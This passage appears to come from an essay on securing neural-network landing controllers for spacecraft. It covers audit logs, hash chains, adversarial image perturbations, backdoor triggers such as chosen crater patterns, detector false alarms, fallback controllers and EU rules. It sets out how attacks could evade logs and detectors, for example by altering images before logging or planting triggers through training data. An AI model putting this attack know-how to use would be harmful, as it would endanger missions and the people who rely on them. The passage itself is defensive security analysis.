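Replaying the log reveals the attack only if the program altered the images after the computer had stored them. If it altered them earlier, the log contains the altered images, which don't match what was below the lander, and the policy responded correctly to those images. The log entry therefore passes the replay check, as an entry from an unattacked descent would, and it would also contain everything that a typical logging rule requires.

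The altered images may still contain evidence of the attack. A perturbation of five grey levels leaves the large features of the terrain recognisable, so an investigator might match an image to a map, work out where the lander was and see that it should not have thrust so hard to the east. The investigator could also run slower, more thorough detectors than the lander had time for. But if the attacker replaced the images with plausible views of a different place, map matching would give the wrong position. And if the false records matched normal ones statistically, as in an illusory attack, no detector could find the attack from those records alone.

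### Missing and unreliable records

Protecting the log from later changes is fairly easy. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Each entry's hash can include the previous one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

where H is the hash function. If the lander sends each hash to Earth as it computes it, nobody can later rewrite entry 87 without causing a mismatch in that hash and every later one. The chain doesn't show that entry 87 was true in the first place, because a compromised computer can compute a perfectly valid hash of a false entry. The Thales team that took over OPS-SAT concealed its activities, so this is a realistic concern.

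The remedy is to record the images on a separate device. Covington's *The European Commission announces a proposal for the first EU Space Act* (2025) describes a similar rule for ground systems, which would require security monitoring to be logically separate from everything else. On a lander, the equivalent would be a recorder with its own connection to the camera, so that malware on the flight computer could not change the images before they were logged.

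Limited bandwidth is harder to overcome. Suppose a lander can send 8,000 bits per second during its descent (an invented figure). One uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take about 52 minutes to send. Even Wang and Aouf's tiny images, at five per second, would need nearly nine times that bandwidth. The three thrust values and a 32-byte hash would fit easily, but engineers can only use the hash to confirm an image they already have, not to reconstruct one.

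Lossy compression may destroy the evidence of an attack because it saves space by discarding faint detail, such as an adversarial perturbation. A compressed image could therefore look right to an engineer and produce a normal thrust command on replay, even though the original image had misled the policy. Thummala and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit a spacecraft's limited downlink by corrupting data in ways that operators can't immediately check.

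If a lander crashes before it can send its stored images, they are lost. Live transmission reduces the loss but may not eliminate it. For example, if the lander makes five log entries per second and the radio sends each one two seconds later, the last ten are lost. These may be the most important, since the simulated rendezvous attacks did the most damage late in the approach. A crash-proof recorder would preserve them, but normally nobody is on the Moon or Mars to retrieve it.

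Engineers can analyse an audit log only after touchdown, so even a complete and accurate one can protect only the next lander, and only against a similar attack.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is dangerous even if every log is genuine, complete and on time, because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. For a landing policy, the trigger might be a small pattern that malware adds to the images, or a particular arrangement of craters. Mission teams often announce landing sites long before launch, so an attacker could choose craters that the lander will pass over.

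Logs from test descents without the trigger contain no trace of the backdoor. Suppose a natural trigger appears in one simulated descent in 10,000. The chance that it never appears in 300 descents, the number that Wang and Aouf flew without an attack, is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

After 30,000 descents, the chance would fall to about 5%. But if the trigger is an artificial pattern that the simulator never renders, ordinary descents will never reveal it, so a perfect safety record is not evidence against a backdoor.

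An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model may never need to contact the spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues note that engineers usually train models on the ground and load them before launch, so access to the training computers is enough. Buyers of commercial components may be unable to inspect the code or find out how the supplier trained the model. A model downloaded from the internet contains whatever its creator put into it, and Thummala and colleagues advise against using such models directly.

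### What a review adds

A security review should ask whether the record is true and what would happen in situations that it doesn't contain. Seven additions to the log would help:

| Addition | Gap it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented origin and signed hashes of the weights and training data | Backdoors and unauthorised changes | Tampering before anyone signed |
| Images signed by the camera | False images from a compromised computer | Changes to the scene itself |
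| An independent sensor | Records that are consistent but false | Errors in quantities it doesn't measure |
| Replay of logged scenes with small perturbations | Attacks absent from the log | Errors that build up over a descent |
| Tests by people who did not build the detector | Attacks the designers overlooked | Attacks the testers overlook too |
| False alarm rates on clean descents | Harm from the detector itself | Conditions missing from the simulator |
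| A rehearsed response to an alarm | Analysis that comes after touchdown | Alarms too late for any response |

None of these would recover images from a lander that crashed before sending them. An independent sensor would at least help the investigation, because its altitude readings take up only a few bytes each and the lander can send them live.

A digital signature links a hash to the holder of a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the data. Before the descent, the lander can recompute the hash of its policy and compare it with the signed one. A mismatch could come from an attack or from radiation flipping bits in memory. Either way, the lander needs a second copy of the weights to fall back on. The signature should also cover the detector and its alarm threshold, because a detector with its threshold set high enough would never raise an alarm. Thummala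 and colleagues point out that an attacker can get a targeted effect by altering stored threshold values.

A backdoored policy can have a valid signature, so the review also needs the origin of the training data, the simulator and the reward. With those, a second team could retrain the policy on separate computers and compare how the two behave. The weights would differ because of randomness in training, but a large difference in behaviour on some rare input would be worth investigating. If the tampering was in the data, though, both policies might have the same backdoor.

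Signing sensor data at the source is already practical in satellite navigation. WAM's *EU ramps up space security measures amid rising satellite threats, orbital congestion* (2026) reports that Europe's Galileo satellites include a digital signature in their signal, which lets receivers detect manipulated positioning data. A lander's camera could similarly sign each image along with a counter, so that an attacker could not pass off an old image as new.

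The signature would cover only the exact image the camera produced. If the flight computer then shrinks it to 24 by 24 pixels, the small image no longer matches the signature, and a program could alter it at that point. Either the camera has to shrink the image, or the log has to keep the original so that investigators can repeat the step. If the signed originals survive, investigators would find the mismatch described earlier when they replay them.

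Replaying logged images through the network can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. For each image, a program searches for the perturbation within a chosen ε that changes the thrust most. With 160 images, five values of ε and 40 search steps for each, this takes 32,000 forward and backward passes, which an ordinary computer can handle easily when the images are only 24 pixels wide. The results would show where in the descent the controller is most fragile, perhaps near the altitudes where it switches policies.

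This kind of replay treats each image separately. The next image in the log shows where the lander went, not where the altered command would have sent it. The team therefore has to continue the worst cases in a simulator until touchdown to find out whether they cause a crash.

People who did not build the detector should choose some of these attacks. Wang and Aouf designed the policy, the attack and the detector, which is normal in a research paper but means the results depend on one group's assumptions. Outside testers should have the weights of both networks and try to mislead the policy without triggering the detector. If they fail, that is stronger evidence that the detector works than another high score against FGSM.

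Running the detector on Wang and Aouf's 300 unattacked descents would be an easy way to start measuring false alarms. If it raised no alarms, the false alarm rate per descent would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound is still far above the one in 10,000 that cautious mission planners might want, but it would be more useful than the published accuracy.

### After an alarm

Wang and Aouf acknowledge that their work "has not thoroughly examined the actual recourse following the detection" of an attack, although the ESA project's stated aims included both detection and a defensive response. This omission is serious because detecting an attack doesn't protect a lander unless there is a workable response.

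The usual proposal is to switch to a fallback controller. Article 15 of the AI Act supports this, but says only that developers *may* use "backup or fail-safe plans". The switch only works if the fallback controller has trustworthy data, a lander it can still control, and enough height and fuel.

The first obstacle for a camera-only lander like Wang and Aouf's is getting trustworthy data, because its fallback controller would receive the same false images as the policy. The lander needs at least altimeter readings and some measure of velocity that don't pass through the compromised part of the computer.

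If the lander has a navigation filter, the filter may also have used false readings in its estimates before the alarm. The lander could store its estimates from the last ten seconds or so, return to one from before the attack, and work forward from it using its accelerometers. With the acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² assumed earlier, this adds only about half a metre of error over ten seconds. However, if a slow attack began before the oldest stored estimate, every stored estimate would be wrong.

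The height needed for a switch follows from the lander's speed v, the deceleration a that the fallback controller can achieve, and the delay t between the start of the attack and the switch:

minimum height = v · t + v² / 2a

This assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. Suppose the lander is descending at 40 m/s, the fallback controller can decelerate it at 4 m/s², and the delay is 1.5 seconds, roughly the time that a detector with a 70% detection rate needs to raise three flags in a row. The lander falls 60 metres during the delay and needs another 200 metres to stop. If the attack begins at 230 metres, the lander hits the ground at about 15 m/s.

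Near the ground, the lander loses most of its remaining height during the delay. At 5 m/s, it needs only about 3 metres to stop but falls 7.5 metres before the switch. Below about 10 metres, it might be better to ignore the alarm and let the policy finish the landing. Engineers should choose that altitude before launch and program it into the lander.

The switch also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who knows that the fallback controller is less precise could trigger the alarm with a perturbation strong enough that the detector is certain to flag it, without having to fool the policy. Switching back whenever the alarm stopped would be worse, since the attacker could make the lander alternate between the two controllers. A one-way switch prevents this, but a single false alarm then leaves the lander on the fallback controller for the rest of the descent.

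For these reasons, the response to an alarm needs as much testing as the detector. A team could force alarms at random altitudes in simulated descents, with and without attacks, to measure how many attacked landings the switch saves and how many normal ones it ruins. If 600 clean descents with a forced switch all landed safely, the team could be 95% confident that the switch ruins fewer than 0.5% of normal landings. That rate was low enough to make switching worthwhile in the earlier example with one attack in 10,000 descents.

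Lin and colleagues' alternative to switching controllers is to act on predicted images. Wang and Aouf similarly suggest finding ways to correct the policy's actions after an alarm. Correction would keep the more precise controller in use, but the lander would still depend on a network that an attacker has just misled. Until someone tests both responses on the same lander, a fallback controller with its own sensors looks safer.

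### How existing guidance compares

Article 15 comes closest to the list above because it mentions poisoning and adversarial examples and covers response as well as detection, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. A developer could perhaps meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting a figure like Wang and Aouf's 96.35% without a false alarm rate. Under the article, the Commission is supposed to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually settle what developers have to report.

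The proposed Space Act does more to address how attackers get in. The Commission's text covers a mission from design and manufacture to disposal. Operators would have to keep an inventory of each mission's assets and their origins, limit each person's access to what their work requires, and check whether their security measures work. The inventory would be a natural place to record where a policy's weights and training data came from.

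EU institutions disagree about whether to require outside testing. Mondaq's *Beyond NIS 2* explains that the Commission's and Council's versions both require penetration tests based on realistic threats, before launch and at least every three years afterwards, as well as authentication between control centres and spacecraft. The Parliament's committee would delete these provisions and leave the matter to NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. But authenticating commands from Earth would not authenticate images from the lander's own camera, and a penetration test might show that an intruder can reach the camera data but not how the policy responds when that data is perturbed.

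In 2024, Thummala and colleagues criticized the guidance for spacecraft engineers. They describe SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attack techniques, as the leading framework for assessing threats to spacecraft. It mentioned poisoned training data only as a way to weaken systems that detect attackers, which would apply to a lander's attack detector but not to its policy. A 2023 guide to satellite cybersecurity from NIST, the US standards institute, did not mention adversarial machine learning. Thummala and colleagues instead refer engineers to NIST's general report on such attacks, which NIST updated in 2025.

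Their recommendations overlap with the list above. They want engineers to treat these attacks as a design constraint from the start, check the supply chain, authenticate access and monitor the model for unusual behaviour. They don't discuss false alarm rates or a fallback controller. They also advise keeping details of the model confidential, which makes a white-box attack harder but shouldn't prevent the mission from giving those details to outside testers.

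Human decisions also belong in the record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. The paper isn't about landers. Nobody supervises a lander's final minute, but people approve the weights, choose the alarm threshold and decide which simulations to repeat after a change of plan. A log of only Hakuto-R's descent would not have shown why ispace's simulations did not adequately cover the cliff.

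### The cost for a small mission

A full review could be too expensive for a university or a start-up, and lawmakers have taken this objection seriously. The Council's compromise text of March 2026 includes a simplified regime for research institutions and small firms, according to *EU Space Act vs NIS2*, an analysis by the law firm E+H. The Parliament's committee also wants more proportionate requirements for small and medium-sized companies.

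The risk of attack alone may not justify the expense of a security review. Suppose a mission costs €100 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that would destroy it. Even a review certain to prevent the attack would be worth only €10,000. If the chance were one in 100, the review would be worth €1 million. Nobody can say which figure is more realistic. ESA cites a count by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of seven hacks against space systems between 2007 and 2016, but adds that such attacks often go unpublished.

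A security review is easier to justify if it also finds ordinary faults. For the same mission, lowering the chance of an accidental crash by one percentage point is worth €1 million. An independent altimeter, a count of false alarms and a rehearsed response would all help against the kinds of accidental failure that destroyed Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R.

The costs also vary. Hashing the weights takes almost no money or computing time. A team that has trained a policy already has a simulator, so it can replay scenes and count false alarms for little more than the engineers' time. Outside testers cost more, though another university group might do the work in exchange for a publication. The independent sensor adds mass and uses power, but many landers need an altimeter anyway. Cameras that sign their images may require new hardware, and a small mission could reasonably leave them out.

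Some duties would probably remain even under a light regime. In the Commission's original proposal, operators with simplified obligations still have to address the loss of control of spacecraft with propulsion, which includes landers. A team that can't afford even the inexpensive checks could instead land with a classical controller and run the learned policy alongside it without letting it command the engines. The mission would then collect real images and measure real false alarm rates for the next team, and an attack on the policy could not crash the lander.
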